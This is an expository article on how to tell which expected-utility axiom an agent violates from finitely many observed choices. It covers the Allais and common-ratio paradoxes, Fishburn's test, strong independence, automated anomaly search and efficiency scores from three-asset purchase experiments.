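# Identifying which expected-utility axiom an agent violates from its observed choices

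## Expected utility, its axioms and what counts as a violation

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice between risky options in economics and in much of philosophy. An agent who follows it assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible outcome, multiplies each utility by the outcome's probability, adds up the products, and picks the option with the largest total. The idea dates from the eighteenth century. Earlier mathematicians had valued a gamble at its average payoff, but in 1728 Nicholas Bernoulli described a gamble for which this gives an absurd answer. The player tosses a coin until it lands heads and collects $1 if that takes one toss, $2 if it takes two, $4 if it takes three, and so on. The average payoff is infinite, yet few people would pay more than a modest sum to play. Gabriel Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli independently proposed averaging what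 the money is worth to the player instead of the money itself. Machina (1990), in *Choice Under Uncertainty*, calculates that a player with $50,000, whose utility is the logarithm of wealth, would value the game at about $9.

For two centuries, expected utility was a sensible proposal with little argument behind it. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern supplied one in the 1947 edition of their book on game theory. They proved that an agent whose rankings of gambles obey a few seemingly modest rules, called axioms, ranks those gambles in order of their expected utility, even if it has never calculated one. An agent whose rankings don't fit the formula must therefore break at least one axiom, but it is much harder to work out which one by observing the agent.

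### Lotteries, preferences and choices

A lottery, in the technical sense, is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Stefánsson stresses in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* that the term covers any risky option whose probabilities the agent knows or is content to act as if it knew, so an operation with a 99% success rate is a lottery. A sure thing is also a lottery, with all the probability on one outcome.

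Two lotteries A and B can be combined into a third, the mixture αA + (1−α)B, which gives A with probability α and B otherwise. If A is $100 for sure and B is a coin flip between $100 and nothing, their half-and-half mixture pays $100 with probability 75%. The theory treats this two-stage mixture as the same thing as a one-stage lottery with a 75% chance of $100. This assumption is called reduction, and Mongin (2019) points out in *The Allais paradox* that agents may be unable or unwilling to accept it.

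A preference is a ranking of options. An agent weakly prefers A to B, written A ≽ B, if it considers A at least as good as B. It strictly prefers A, written A ≻ B, if it also does not consider B at least as good as A, and it is indifferent if it considers each at least as good as the other. A choice is the observable event of an agent taking A when B was also on offer. Inferring preferences from choices requires assuming that agents choose what they prefer. Some economists have gone further and defined preference as a tendency to choose, under the name "revealed preference". Mongin notes that both sides in the early disputes over expected utility theory assumed that choices match preferences.

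Even if we grant that assumption, an agent that takes A over B might be indifferent and have picked at random. Lim and Strzalecki (2026), in *Axioms and Anomalies with Finite Data*, nevertheless treat each recorded choice as a strict preference, with good reason. If taking A showed only that A is at least as good as B, no record of choices could count against the theory, because an agent indifferent between all options could have produced it. On their reading, a set of choices is EU-consistent if at least one expected-utility function ranks every chosen option strictly above the rejected one. When no such function exists, the choices violate the theory, but showing which axiom they violate takes further argument.

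### The axioms

Textbooks differ on the exact list, but these five conditions do the work:

- Completeness: the agent can rank any two lotteries, if only as equally good. Someone with no view on how curing cancer compares with ending poverty, not even that they tie, breaks it.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a coffee drinker who breaks it, preferring one lump of sugar to two and two to three (neighbouring cups taste the same, and less sugar is healthier) but three to one, because that difference is there to taste.
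- Continuity: if A ≻ B ≻ C, then some mixture of A and C is better than B, and some other mixture of A and C is worse than B. A person who likes two candy bars better than one, and one better than sudden death, but would accept no risk of death, however tiny, for the extra bar, breaks it.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes which is preferred. If you prefer tea to coffee, you should prefer a 30% chance of tea (and otherwise cake) to a 30% chance of coffee (and otherwise cake).
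- Dominance: moving probability from a worse outcome to a better one makes a lottery better. A 60% chance of $100 beats a 50% chance of $100.

Completeness and transitivity are together called ordering. Continuity looks the easiest axiom to reject, since many people say they would never stake their life on winning £10. Stefánsson replies that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a £10 note they had dropped.

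Independence already implies the core of dominance. If an agent prefers $100 to nothing, independence requires it to prefer any mixture containing $100 to the same mixture with nothing in place of the $100, and replacing nothing with $100 shifts probability from a worse outcome to a better one. But an agent can always respect dominance and still violate independence. *Ever Since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests dominance separately, as a condition that most rival theories keep when they give up independence.

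Most of the theory's content comes from the independence axiom, which has also drawn most of the criticism. According to Mongin, von Neumann and Morgenstern's appendix did not contain it as a separate condition, and economists isolated it only over the following years. Machina gives the usual defence, which uses a coin toss. Suppose you will get lottery C if the coin lands tails, and before the toss someone asks whether you would like A or B if it lands heads. Your answer makes no difference if the coin lands tails, and if it lands heads you face a plain choice between A and B, so you should answer as you would if that were the only choice.

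Two versions of the axiom are in use, and the difference between them matters a good deal for diagnosis. In both, C is any lottery and α is any probability strictly between 0 and 1.

- One-directional independence: if A ≻ B, then αA + (1−α)C ≻ αB + (1−α)C.
- Biconditional independence: A ≽ B if and only if αA + (1−α)C ≽ αB + (1−α)C.

The one-directional version of independence only lets us infer a preference between mixtures from a preference between their parts. The biconditional version also lets us remove the part that two mixtures share and infer a preference between the remaining parts from the preference between the mixtures. Gustafsson observes that the standard axiomatization needs only the one-directional version, because the other direction follows when ordering and continuity are added. An observer who wants to test independence without assuming that the agent satisfies the other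 axioms cannot treat the two versions as equivalent.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Write A(z) for the probability that lottery A gives to outcome z. The theorem states that an agent's preferences over all lotteries on a finite set of outcomes satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence if and only if there is a function u, assigning a number to each outcome, such that the agent ranks lotteries by

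U(A) = Σ u(z) · A(z),

where the sum runs over all the outcomes. A result of this kind, matching a set of axioms with a formula, is a representation theorem. *Representation* is the right word, since nothing in the theorem requires the agent to have the numbers in mind. The mathematics is not in dispute, and *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) contains a version in the proof-checking language Lean.

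One half of the proof takes a line. If the formula holds, then

U(αA + (1−α)C) − U(αB + (1−α)C) = α[U(A) − U(B)].

The shared lottery C cancels, and multiplying by a positive α doesn't change the sign, so the mixtures are ranked in the same order as A and B, as both versions of independence require.

The other half constructs u from preferences. For each outcome z, u(z) is the probability at which the agent is indifferent between getting z for sure and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability u(z) and the worst otherwise. Continuity guarantees that such a probability exists. If each outcome in a lottery A is replaced with its matching gamble, independence guarantees that the agent is indifferent between A and the resulting lottery. That lottery gives only the best or the worst outcome, and its chance of giving the best is Σ u(z) · A(z). The agent therefore prefers whichever lottery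 makes that chance larger.

Stefánsson illustrates the measuring step with someone who prefers apples to bananas and bananas to citrus. This person is indifferent between a banana and a gamble with a 75% chance of an apple and a 25% chance of citrus, so the banana's utility is three quarters of the way from citrus to apple. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, as with temperature, but the ratios of differences between utilities are fixed.

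### The probability triangle

With only three outcomes, expected utility theory can be drawn as a diagram. Call the outcomes worst, middle and best, with utilities u₁, u₂ and u₃ and probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. The probabilities sum to 1, so p₁ and p₃ determine p₂, and each lottery is a point in a triangle with p₁ on the horizontal axis and p₃ on the vertical axis. The corner at the origin gives the middle outcome for certain. Moving left or up shifts probability towards better outcomes.

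Dembo and colleagues use the picture to separate what each axiom contributes. Ordering and continuity yield a map of indifference curves (lines joining lotteries that the agent likes equally) which never cross. Dominance fixes the direction of improvement, towards the top left. So far the curves may bend and spread however they please. Independence then makes them straight and parallel, and a little algebra shows why. All the lotteries with expected utility k satisfy

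u₁p₁ + u₂(1 − p₁ − p₃) + u₃p₃ = k.

Solving for p₃ gives a straight line with slope (u₂ − u₁)/(u₃ − u₂). The slope does not depend on the level k, so all the curves are parallel. A steeper slope means more aversion to risk, because the agent needs a larger increase in the probability of the best outcome to accept a given increase in the probability of the worst. One slope therefore determines every choice in the triangle. This is a strong restriction, and two well-chosen questions can be enough to show that an agent violates it.

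### Two patterns that do not fit

Maurice Allais, a French economist, found such a pair of questions in 1952. His prizes were 100 and 500 million francs, and later writers mostly use dollars. Suppose that someone will draw one of a hundred numbered tickets:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| L2 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
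| L3 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| L4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Lottery L1 pays a million for sure. L2 has an 89% chance of a million, a 10% chance of 5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many people choose L1 over L2. Replacing the 89% chance of a million in both lotteries with an 89% chance of nothing gives L3, which has an 11% chance of a million, and L4, which has a 10% chance of 5 million. Many of the same people choose L4 over L3.

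No utility function is consistent with choosing both L1 over L2 and L4 over L3. Set the utility of nothing at 0 and that of 5 million at 1, and let m be the utility of 1 million. Choosing L1 requires m > 0.10 + 0.89m, which means m > 10/11. Choosing L4 requires 0.10 > 0.11m, which means m < 10/11. In the triangle, the line from L1 to L2 and the line from L3 to L4 both have slope 10. Choosing L1 requires indifference curves steeper than that, and choosing L4 requires flatter ones.

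Economists call this the common-consequence effect, because the pairs differ only in the consequence that both options share. Machina's explanation is that the better the prize tails would have brought, the less willing people are to gamble if the coin lands heads. Someone who has just missed a near-certain million wants no further risk, while someone who was probably going to get nothing may as well try for the 5 million. On this account, the shared part of a lottery affects people's preferences over the rest, which violates independence.

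The Allais preferences violate biconditional independence, but Gustafsson notes that they do not by themselves violate the one-directional version. Removing the shared tickets reduces both pairs to a choice between a million for sure and a 10-in-11 chance of 5 million. Under biconditional independence, choosing L1 implies that the sure million is better and choosing L4 implies that it is worse, which is a contradiction. One-directional independence has to start from a preference between these two reduced options, and the agent's choices don't include that comparison.

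Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made the other pattern famous in 1979. They offered people a choice between $3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of $4,000, then between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. The pattern is called the common-ratio effect because the second pair divides every chance of winning in the first by four. *The Two Faces of Independence* (Burghart, Epper and Fehr, 2014) describes each scaled-down option as a mixture of 0.25 of the original option and 0.75 of the worst outcome, nothing. If $4,000 has utility 1 and nothing has utility 0, choosing the sure $3,000 implies that its utility is above 0.8, while choosing the 20% chance of $4,000 implies that it is below 0.8. In Kahneman and Tversky's figures, which Lim and Strzalecki repeat, 20% of participants took the risky option in the original pair and 65% did in the scaled-down pair, so at least 45% must have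 switched from the safe option to the risky one.

Neither effect appears in every experiment. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, call the common-consequence effect a "fragile empirical finding" that is more likely to appear when the payoffs are large and hypothetical. Their companion study, *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2022), reports counts for both effects. Of 81 experimental designs built on Allais's choices, 38 produced his pattern, 27 produced no effect and 16 produced the reverse. Of 143 common-ratio designs, 85 produced the effect, 43 produced no effect and 15 produced the reverse. Many people do make choices that no expected-utility function can match, but how many depends heavily on how the experimenter sets the question.

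### Why it matters which axiom fails

Much of the case for obeying the axioms rests on the claim that an agent who violates them can be exploited. A money pump is a series of offers that leads an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knows the whole series in advance. In the simplest example, an academic who prefers contract A to B, B to C and C to A pays a dean $20 for each of three swaps and ends up with the original contract, $60 poorer.

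We cannot assess whether an agent is exploitable until we know which axiom it violates. The essay *On The Independence Axiom* criticizes the popular argument that anyone who violates the axioms can be pumped in this way. That argument treats the axioms as a single package, but the dean's trick requires cyclic preferences, which a person who chooses L1 and L4 has not revealed. Gustafsson has to build a separate argument for each axiom, with its own assumptions, and for continuity he finds only what he calls "almost a money-pump argument". The algebra of the Allais and common-ratio choices rules out every utility function but does not identify the violated axiom. As Mongin remarks of Allais's example, blaming independence takes a further argument.

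## What a finite list of choices can and cannot prove

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes that we know how the agent ranks every pair of lotteries, and there are infinitely many pairs. An observer has answers to only finitely many questions. Lim and Strzalecki, writing in June 2026, show that this difference matters. Suppose a program checks such a list of answers against each axiom exactly as written, and we give it the usual Allais choices, L1 over L2 and L4 over L3. Completeness holds because the agent answered every question. Transitivity holds because no chain of choices links one pair to the other. Independence holds because it applies only when one pair is the other pair mixed with some third lottery, and neither Allais pair is a mixture of the other. The program reports no violation, although no utility function fits both choices.

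The contradiction appears only when we combine the axioms and deduce things about lotteries that nobody offered the agent. There are infinitely many such deductions, so a program can't try them all.

### Fishburn's condition

Peter Fishburn found a way around this problem in *Separation theorems and expected utilities* (1975). His method skips the axioms and tests directly whether a suitable utility function exists. It represents each lottery as a list of probabilities, one for each outcome, and subtracts the rejected lottery from the chosen one for each choice. The choices are EU-consistent exactly when no weighted average of these differences, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1, equals zero for every outcome.

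For the Allais choices, the subtraction goes like this:

| | Nothing | $1 million | $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 (chosen) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| L2 (rejected) | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| L1 − L2 | −0.01 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| L4 (chosen) | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| L3 (rejected) | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0 |
| L4 − L3 | +0.01 | −0.11 | +0.10 |

The two differences are exact opposites, so weighting each by one half gives zero, and no expected-utility function fits. Someone who chose L1 and L3 would have produced the same difference twice, and no weighted average of those is zero.

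The common-ratio choices cancel only with unequal weights. Subtracting the rejected option's probabilities of nothing, $3,000 and $4,000 from the chosen option's gives one list for each choice. Choosing $3,000 for sure over an 80% chance of $4,000 gives (−0.20, +1, −0.80). Choosing a 20% chance of $4,000 over a 25% chance of $3,000 gives (+0.05, −0.25, +0.20). One fifth of the first list plus four fifths of the second is zero.

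If a weighted average of the differences is zero, no utility function fits the choices. When we multiply each entry in a difference by the utility of its outcome and add up the products, we get the expected utility of the chosen lottery minus that of the rejected one. If the theory holds, this number is positive for every choice, so any weighted average of these numbers is positive too. But if the differences average to a list of zeros, these numbers must average to zero with the same weights, whatever the utilities are.

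The converse can be proved geometrically. Each difference can be drawn as an arrow from one common point. If no weighted average of the arrows leads back to that point, then some plane through it has all the arrows strictly on one side. The coordinates of a vector perpendicular to that plane, pointing to the arrows' side, are the utilities. This step uses Gordan's lemma.

Computers can also check Fishburn's condition quickly, even for long lists of choices, because it amounts to a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem.

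### Can completeness take the blame for the Allais choices?

When a list fails Fishburn's test, the weights show which choices conflict, but not which axiom the agent violates. The axiom seems easier to identify in the common-ratio case, because the agent has chosen between the two original options and also between the same options mixed with a 75% chance of nothing. Its answers contradict independence directly, provided that it treats each mixture as the equivalent one-stage lottery.

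The Allais choices don't include that direct comparison. Removing the shared tickets from either pair leaves the same two options, P (a million for sure) and Q (a 10-in-11 chance of 5 million). As we saw, the choices violate biconditional independence whatever the agent thinks of P and Q, but the one-directional version applies only if the agent has a preference between them.

If the agent prefers P, its choice of L4 violates the one-directional axiom, and if it prefers Q, its choice of L1 does. But the agent may neither prefer one to the other nor consider them equally good. In that case neither argument applies, and the agent seems to violate completeness instead.

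This defence of independence fails for the axiom stated in terms of strict preference, because we can start from the choices that the agent did make. Mix L1 and L2 half-and-half with L4. Since the agent prefers L1 to L2, it must prefer X to Y, where

- X = ½L1 + ½L4 gives nothing with probability 45%, a million with 50% and 5 million with 5%
- Y = ½L2 + ½L4 gives nothing with probability 45.5%, a million with 44.5% and 5 million with 10%.

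Because the agent prefers L4 to L3, one-directional independence requires it to prefer ½L4 + ½L2 to ½L3 + ½L2. The first mixture is Y, and the second has the same probabilities as X. The agent would then have to strictly prefer X to Y and also Y to X, which is impossible by the definition of strict preference. It therefore violates one-directional independence even if it has no view about P and Q.

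One version of the one-directional axiom uses weak preference: if A ≽ B, then αA + (1−α)C ≽ αB + (1−α)C. Under this version, the same mixing shows only that X and Y are equally good, which is not a contradiction, so completeness matters. An agent with complete preferences must rank P at least as high as Q or Q at least as high as P, and either ranking conflicts with one of its choices. An agent that does not rank P against Q could make both Allais choices and still obey the weak axiom.

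But this agent would have to violate either transitivity or a common form of continuity, as well as completeness. It prefers L4 to L3, and mixing both with a suitable third lottery implies that L2 is at least as good as a lottery one ninetieth of the way from L2 to L1. Repeating this step and applying transitivity shows that L2 is at least as good as lotteries arbitrarily close to L1. Under this form of continuity, a weak preference that holds arbitrarily close to a lottery also holds for the lottery itself, so L2 would be at least as good as L1, which contradicts the first choice.

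*Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Manolo 2002, a pseudonymous version of a paper that Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok published in 2004) proves that an agent violating only completeness can be described by a set of utility functions. The agent considers A at least as good as B exactly when every function in the set ranks A at least as high as B. For each preference in a finite list of the agent's strict preferences, some function in the set ranks the chosen option strictly higher, and no function ranks it lower. Adding one such function for each preference gives a single utility function that fits the whole list. Incompleteness alone therefore cannot explain why a finite list of strict preferences fails Fishburn's test.

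That conclusion depends on the choices expressing preferences. An agent forced to choose between two options when it has no view about how they compare will pick arbitrarily, and arbitrary picks can contradict each other. The plausible way to blame completeness for the Allais choices is therefore to claim that at least one of them did not express a preference. Reduction may also be the violated axiom, since every version of the argument treats two-stage mixtures with the same final probabilities as the same lottery.

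### Strong independence

Lim and Strzalecki turn Fishburn's condition back into an axiom that we can compare with ordinary independence. Their strong independence axiom says that if A ≻ B, and C − D = λ(A − B) for some positive number λ, then C ≻ D. In the probability triangle, the line from D to C is parallel to the line from B to A and points the same way. Ordinary independence covers only parallel pairs in which mixing both lotteries with a third has shortened the line between them. It doesn't connect the Allais pairs, because their lines are equally long, but strong independence does, with λ = 1.

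Longer lists can contain contradictions that no two choices reveal. The k-pair version handles these. Suppose that the agent prefers A₁ to B₁, A₂ to B₂ and so on up to Aₖ₋₁ to Bₖ₋₁, and that

Aₖ − Bₖ = λ₁(A₁ − B₁) + … + λₖ₋₁(Aₖ₋₁ − Bₖ₋₁),

where none of the λs is negative. Then the agent must prefer Aₖ to Bₖ. Lim and Strzalecki prove that a list of n choices is EU-consistent if and only if it satisfies the n-pair version. If the lotteries involve only m outcomes, and m is smaller than n, checking the m-pair version is enough. With three outcomes, any contradictory list therefore contains a contradiction among at most three of its choices, however long it is.

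Every violation of the original axioms also violates the strong axiom, because the strong axiom contains their combined consequences. For the same reason, a violation of the strong axiom is weak evidence about which original axiom failed. Suppose an agent chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. Regret theory, a rival to expected utility, allows this cycle. Since A − C = (A − B) + (B − C), the agent violates three-pair strong independence, but transitivity alone rules out the cycle, without ordinary independence.

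The axiom also doesn't save any computing time. A literal check goes through every ordering of the list, with the two lotteries in each pair either way round. Ten choices have about 3.7 billion such arrangements, whereas Fishburn's condition needs checking only once.

### Questions that cannot expose a violation

Some experimenters draw their lotteries at random so that their own expectations don't influence the questions. Lim and Strzalecki prove that if the prizes come from a continuous range, such an experiment cannot refute expected utility theory. The answers will be consistent with the theory with probability 1, whatever the participants choose and however many questions they answer.

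This is because two randomly drawn prizes almost never coincide. If $12.37 appears in only one lottery, nothing elsewhere on the list can cancel its entry in Fishburn's differences, so no weighted average that includes that choice is zero. We can therefore give $12.37 whatever utility we need to explain the choice. Allais could expose violations because he used the same three prizes in both questions.

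In practice, experimenters round prizes to about the nearest cent, so some could coincide. Lim and Strzalecki therefore checked choices13k, the largest collection of pairwise lottery choices, whose designers drew the questions at random. They kept the 4,741 people who had answered at least two of the simpler questions. None of these people could have violated expected utility theory, whatever answers they gave.

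If we also require that more money is always better, 2,035 of the 4,741 people faced questions on which a violation was possible, and 414 of them committed one. (When someone gave different answers to repetitions of a question, this count uses the more frequent answer.) These choices violate the combination of expected utility and dominance, so they don't show a violation of expected utility alone. The Allais and common-ratio patterns do, because they rule out every utility function, including those on which less money is better, but patterns of that kind cannot appear in choices13k.

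### Searching for contradictions by machine

Allais needed ingenuity to find his pair of questions, but Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) automate the search in *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies*. They look for minimal sets of choices that no utility function fits, where removing any one choice makes the rest consistent. These sets are useful for diagnosis because every choice in them contributes to the contradiction.

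The first method uses two optimizers with opposing goals. One generates questions, and a model of human choice predicts the answers. The other finds the expected-utility function that best fits those answers. The first optimizer scores higher when the remaining error is larger. The second method starts from a single question and changes its prizes and probabilities in small steps. Each step changes the model's prediction without changing the prediction of any expected-utility function.

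Mullainathan and Rambachan trained a small neural network on 8,831 questions from choices13k to predict people's choices. Their search, which required utility to increase with money, found 881 contradictions among lotteries with two prizes and 1,982 among lotteries with three. In most cases (753 and 1,634 respectively), the network predicted that people would choose a dominated lottery, which violates dominance within a single question.

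The remaining two-prize contradictions fall into three families, one of which includes the common-ratio effect as a special case. Another, which Mullainathan and Rambachan call the strict dominance effect, looks much like Allais's paradox but has a different diagnosis. In one example, a simulated agent prefers $7.17 for sure to a gamble with a 78% chance of $8.98 and a 22% chance of $6.71. In the second choice, the safe option is better, with a 55% chance of $8.04 and $7.17 otherwise, and the gamble is worse, with only a 51% chance of $8.98. The agent now takes the gamble. By dominance, the improved safe option is better than the original, and the original gamble is better than the worsened one. Since the agent preferred the original safe option to the original gamble, transitivity implies that it should prefer the improved safe option to the worsened gamble. This derivation doesn't use independence,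 so the pattern points to a violation of ordering or dominance.

Lim and Strzalecki ask how a network could learn to distinguish expected utility from rival theories when its training data does not distinguish them. Part of the answer is that the contradictions are in the network's predictions about new questions, which it makes by generalizing from average choices on similar ones. These contradictions are conjectures about human behaviour, and Mullainathan and Rambachan tested 60 of them on 1,047 paid participants. People violated expected utility in 11.4% of cases in the family that includes the common-ratio effect, and in 7.2% of cases with three-prize lotteries. By comparison, 16% of responses showed Allais's pattern across earlier experiments with real payments. Some of these violations could be mistakes, and Lim and Strzalecki have designed separate questions to rule that out.

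Lim and Strzalecki also extended the search. They built 50 two-prize lotteries from five fixed prizes and five fixed probabilities, and checked all 749,700 pairs of questions exactly. Simulated agents answered the questions without random errors, following a version of prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities. With one of the parameter settings that Mullainathan and Rambachan used, 834 pairs were contradictory. None belonged to the three named families, and none violated dominance or two-pair strong independence taken separately.

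Suppose an agent prefers A to B. By independence, it should prefer the mixture of A and C to the same mixture of B and C. Now take a lottery D that is slightly worse than the mixture of B and C and dominated by it. By dominance and transitivity, the agent should prefer the mixture of A and C to D, but it chooses D. We can't tell whether it violated independence, dominance or transitivity, because no question included the mixture of B and C. The only way to find out is to ask the agent about that mixture.

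### Axioms that no list can refute

Transitivity is a claim about all options, so one observed cycle refutes it. Continuity requires that if A ≻ B ≻ C, *some* mixture of A and C is better than B, so to refute it we would have to see the agent turn down every mixture. Someone who would accept no risk of death for an extra candy bar can refuse a risk of one in a thousand, then one in a million, then one in a trillion. An expected-utility function that makes death bad enough will fit any finite number of such refusals.

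Even if no observation could refute continuity alone, it may have testable consequences when combined with other axioms, as *Topological Connectedness and Behavioral Assumptions on Preferences* (2018) argues. *The Model Theory of Falsification* (2022) discusses an opposing argument that the economist Itzhak Gilboa made about another technical axiom: if no observation could refute an assumption, adding it does not restrict the theory. Mononen's *The Empirical Content of Expected Utility* shows that whether continuity adds testable content depends on the form of independence. Completeness, transitivity and a strong form of independence already contain everything testable in the theory, so continuity adds nothing testable. With weaker forms of independence in common use, continuity does add testable content. For example, without completeness, the Allais choices are compatible with transitivity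 and the weak one-directional independence axiom, but not once continuity is added.

Forced choices cannot refute completeness either, because an agent that has to choose will pick one option even if it cannot compare the options. *An algebraic approach to revealed preferences* (2021) proves a related result for a broad class of theories, using an algorithm that fills in unobserved comparisons in a way that fits the theory. To find a gap in an agent's preferences, we need other evidence, such as whether it declines to choose when it is allowed to.

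A list that passes Fishburn's test doesn't prove that the agent maximizes expected utility, since its next choice may contradict the earlier ones. Even if the agent does maximize expected utility, more data may not lead us to its utility function. *Recovering Utility* (2023) points out that utility functions fitted to larger and larger finite sets of choices can converge to the wrong one.

### Choosing questions that narrow the suspects

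We can learn more from a short list of choices if we choose questions that test particular assumptions separately. *Revealed Invariant Preference* (2024) shows what any set of "invariance" axioms implies for observed choices, so an observer can test a few axioms without assuming the rest. If the choices contradict a smaller set of axioms, the other axioms aren't needed to explain the failure.

*Savage in the Market* (Echenique and Saito, 2015) shows how much two observations can reveal in a related setting where the agent forms its own probabilities. An investor buys one asset that pays out if it rains and another that pays out if it stays dry. In subjective expected utility theory with risk aversion, the investor has a fixed belief about the chance of rain and the same utility function for money in either weather.

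Suppose the rain asset costs twice as much as the dry asset, and an investor buys 4 units of the rain asset and 3 of the dry. A risk-averse investor would pay double for the larger holding only if rain seemed at least twice as likely as dry weather. Later, with more to spend and equal prices, the same investor buys 5 units of the rain asset and 6 of the dry, which implies that dry weather seemed at least as likely as rain. No fixed belief fits both purchases, but an investor who values money differently in the two kinds of weather could have made both. The assumption that fails is therefore a stable belief combined with a single utility function for money, and the investor may still be adding up separate values for rain and dry weather.

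A different pair of purchases would be evidence that the investor does not add up separate values for the two kinds of weather. Suppose the investor buys more of the rain asset and less of the dry asset when the rain asset is relatively more expensive. Echenique and Saito show that no risk-averse investor who adds up separate values would do this, even if the value of money depends on the weather.

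## Separating failures of ordering and dominance from failures of independence

Most Allais-style experiments offer people a few pairs of lotteries and assume they obey ordering and dominance. When the answers don't fit expected utility theory, the experimenter blames independence, even though the questions were unlikely to reveal violations of the other axioms. Asset experiments can reveal violations of all three. Participants buy assets at prices that change from round to round, much like the investor who bet on rain and dry weather.

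In the simplest design, a participant divides a budget between two assets. One pays a dollar per unit if a fair coin lands heads, and the other pays the same if it lands tails. Each purchase is a choice from infinitely many affordable combinations, so we learn much more from it than from a choice between two options.

### When purchases contradict each other

Suppose someone spends $100 on each of two occasions. The numbers are from *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (Echenique, 2021), multiplied by 100.

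| | Price of heads asset | Price of tails asset | Units bought (heads, tails) | Cost of the other combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First purchase | $0.50 | $1.00 | 40, 80 | $50 |
| Second purchase | $1.00 | $0.50 | 100, 0 | $80 |

On each occasion, the buyer could have had the other combination and kept some money. Economists say that a purchase reveals a preference for the chosen combination over any other that cost no more, and a strict preference over any that cost less. Two axioms restrict these revealed preferences:

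- The weak axiom of revealed preference: no two purchases reveal opposite preferences between the same two combinations, if at least one of those preferences is strict.
- The generalized axiom of revealed preference: no chain of revealed preferences, however long, leads from a combination back to itself, if at least one link is strict.

The buyer in the table breaks both. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases satisfies the generalized axiom if and only if some continuous utility function that increases with the amount of each asset fits every purchase. Without the requirement that utility increases, a constant function would fit any set of purchases, because a buyer who is indifferent between all combinations could have bought anything.

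Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, prove the theorem by assigning two numbers to each purchase t: a utility uₜ and a positive number λₜ, the value of an extra dollar on that occasion. For every pair of purchases s and t, the numbers must satisfy

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ × (cost of s at t's prices − cost of t at t's prices).

If such numbers exist, we can construct a utility function that fits by giving each combination the lowest value of the right-hand side across all purchases t. In the table, the two conditions are u₂ ≤ u₁ − 50λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 20λ₂. Each utility would have to be lower than the other, so no such numbers exist.

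Economists have since found similar tests for narrower classes of utility function. One of them, for homothetic functions, is relevant to the next section, which divides the independence axiom into parts.

### The efficiency score

Few people could make fifty purchases without a slip, so Afriat proposed measuring how badly a set of purchases fails the test, rather than only whether it fails. We shrink every budget by the same proportion when working out what the buyer could have afforded, and stop as soon as the contradictions vanish. The fraction of the budget that remains is the efficiency score, or critical cost efficiency index. In the table, the score is 0.8, because once we count the $100 budget as slightly less than $80, the first combination is no longer affordable on the second occasion and only one revealed preference is left.

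Many researchers would say that this buyer wasted 20% of the money. Echenique objects that "waste" implies the buyer could have reached some level of well-being for less, and no utility function fits these purchases. If the buyer only wanted to own the same two combinations, buying each at the other's prices would have cost $130 instead of $200, a saving of 35%. A trader who bought each combination at the lower prices and sold it to this buyer at the higher ones would make the $70 difference. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) describes a money pump index based on this idea, although the buyer here doesn't know the later prices in advance. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (Polisson and Quah, 2024) defends the more careful reading of the 20% figure, that some utility function ranks each purchase at least as high as everything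 that would have cost over 20% less.

The score also depends on how severe the contradictions are, not how common they are. Echenique imagines two buyers, Alice and Bob, who each switch between the same two sets of tastes. Alice follows one set in nine rounds out of ten and Bob alternates, yet both score 0.8.

### Why three assets are better than two

The weak axiom rules out contradictions between two purchases, and the generalized axiom also rules out longer cycles. A buyer who satisfies the weak axiom but violates the generalized one seems to have complete preferences that aren't transitive. In 1958 Hugh Rose proved that no buyer can do this when there are only two goods, because every longer cycle contains a direct contradiction between two purchases. A two-asset experiment therefore can't distinguish a failure of completeness from a failure of transitivity.

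With three goods it can happen. Suppose that a shopper with $2 buys

- an apple when an apple costs $2, a banana $1 and a lemon $3
- a banana when a banana costs $2, a lemon $1 and an apple $3
- a lemon when a lemon costs $2, an apple $1 and a banana $3.

The shopper has revealed strict preferences for apples over bananas, bananas over lemons and lemons over apples. No two purchases contradict each other directly, because the fruit that would have produced the contradiction was too expensive each time.

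A breach of the weak axiom rules out a single fixed preference between the two combinations, including the kind that regret theory and other theories of nontransitive choice assume. Dembo and colleagues treat a breach as a sign of incomplete preferences, since complete preferences would rule it out even if they were not transitive. But a buyer who changed their mind or clicked on the wrong point could also violate the axiom.

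### The three-asset experiment

Dembo and colleagues recruited 168 undergraduates at Berkeley and UCLA. Each made 50 purchases of three assets, and each asset paid one token per unit in one of three equally likely states. For each purchase, participants clicked on the combination they wanted on a three-dimensional graph of their budget. A computer drew the prices at random. Participants didn't learn which state had occurred until the end, when the computer picked one round to pay out in dollars.

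Each participant received three efficiency scores. The first measures how closely the participant's purchases fit some increasing utility function. The second also requires the function to respect dominance, and the third requires it to have the expected-utility form. Each requirement includes the previous one, so the scores can only stay the same or fall from the first to the third.

When the states are equally likely, dominance implies that nobody should buy less of a cheaper asset than of a more expensive one, because swapping the two amounts would give the same chances of the same payoffs for less money. The buyer in the table makes this mistake both times.

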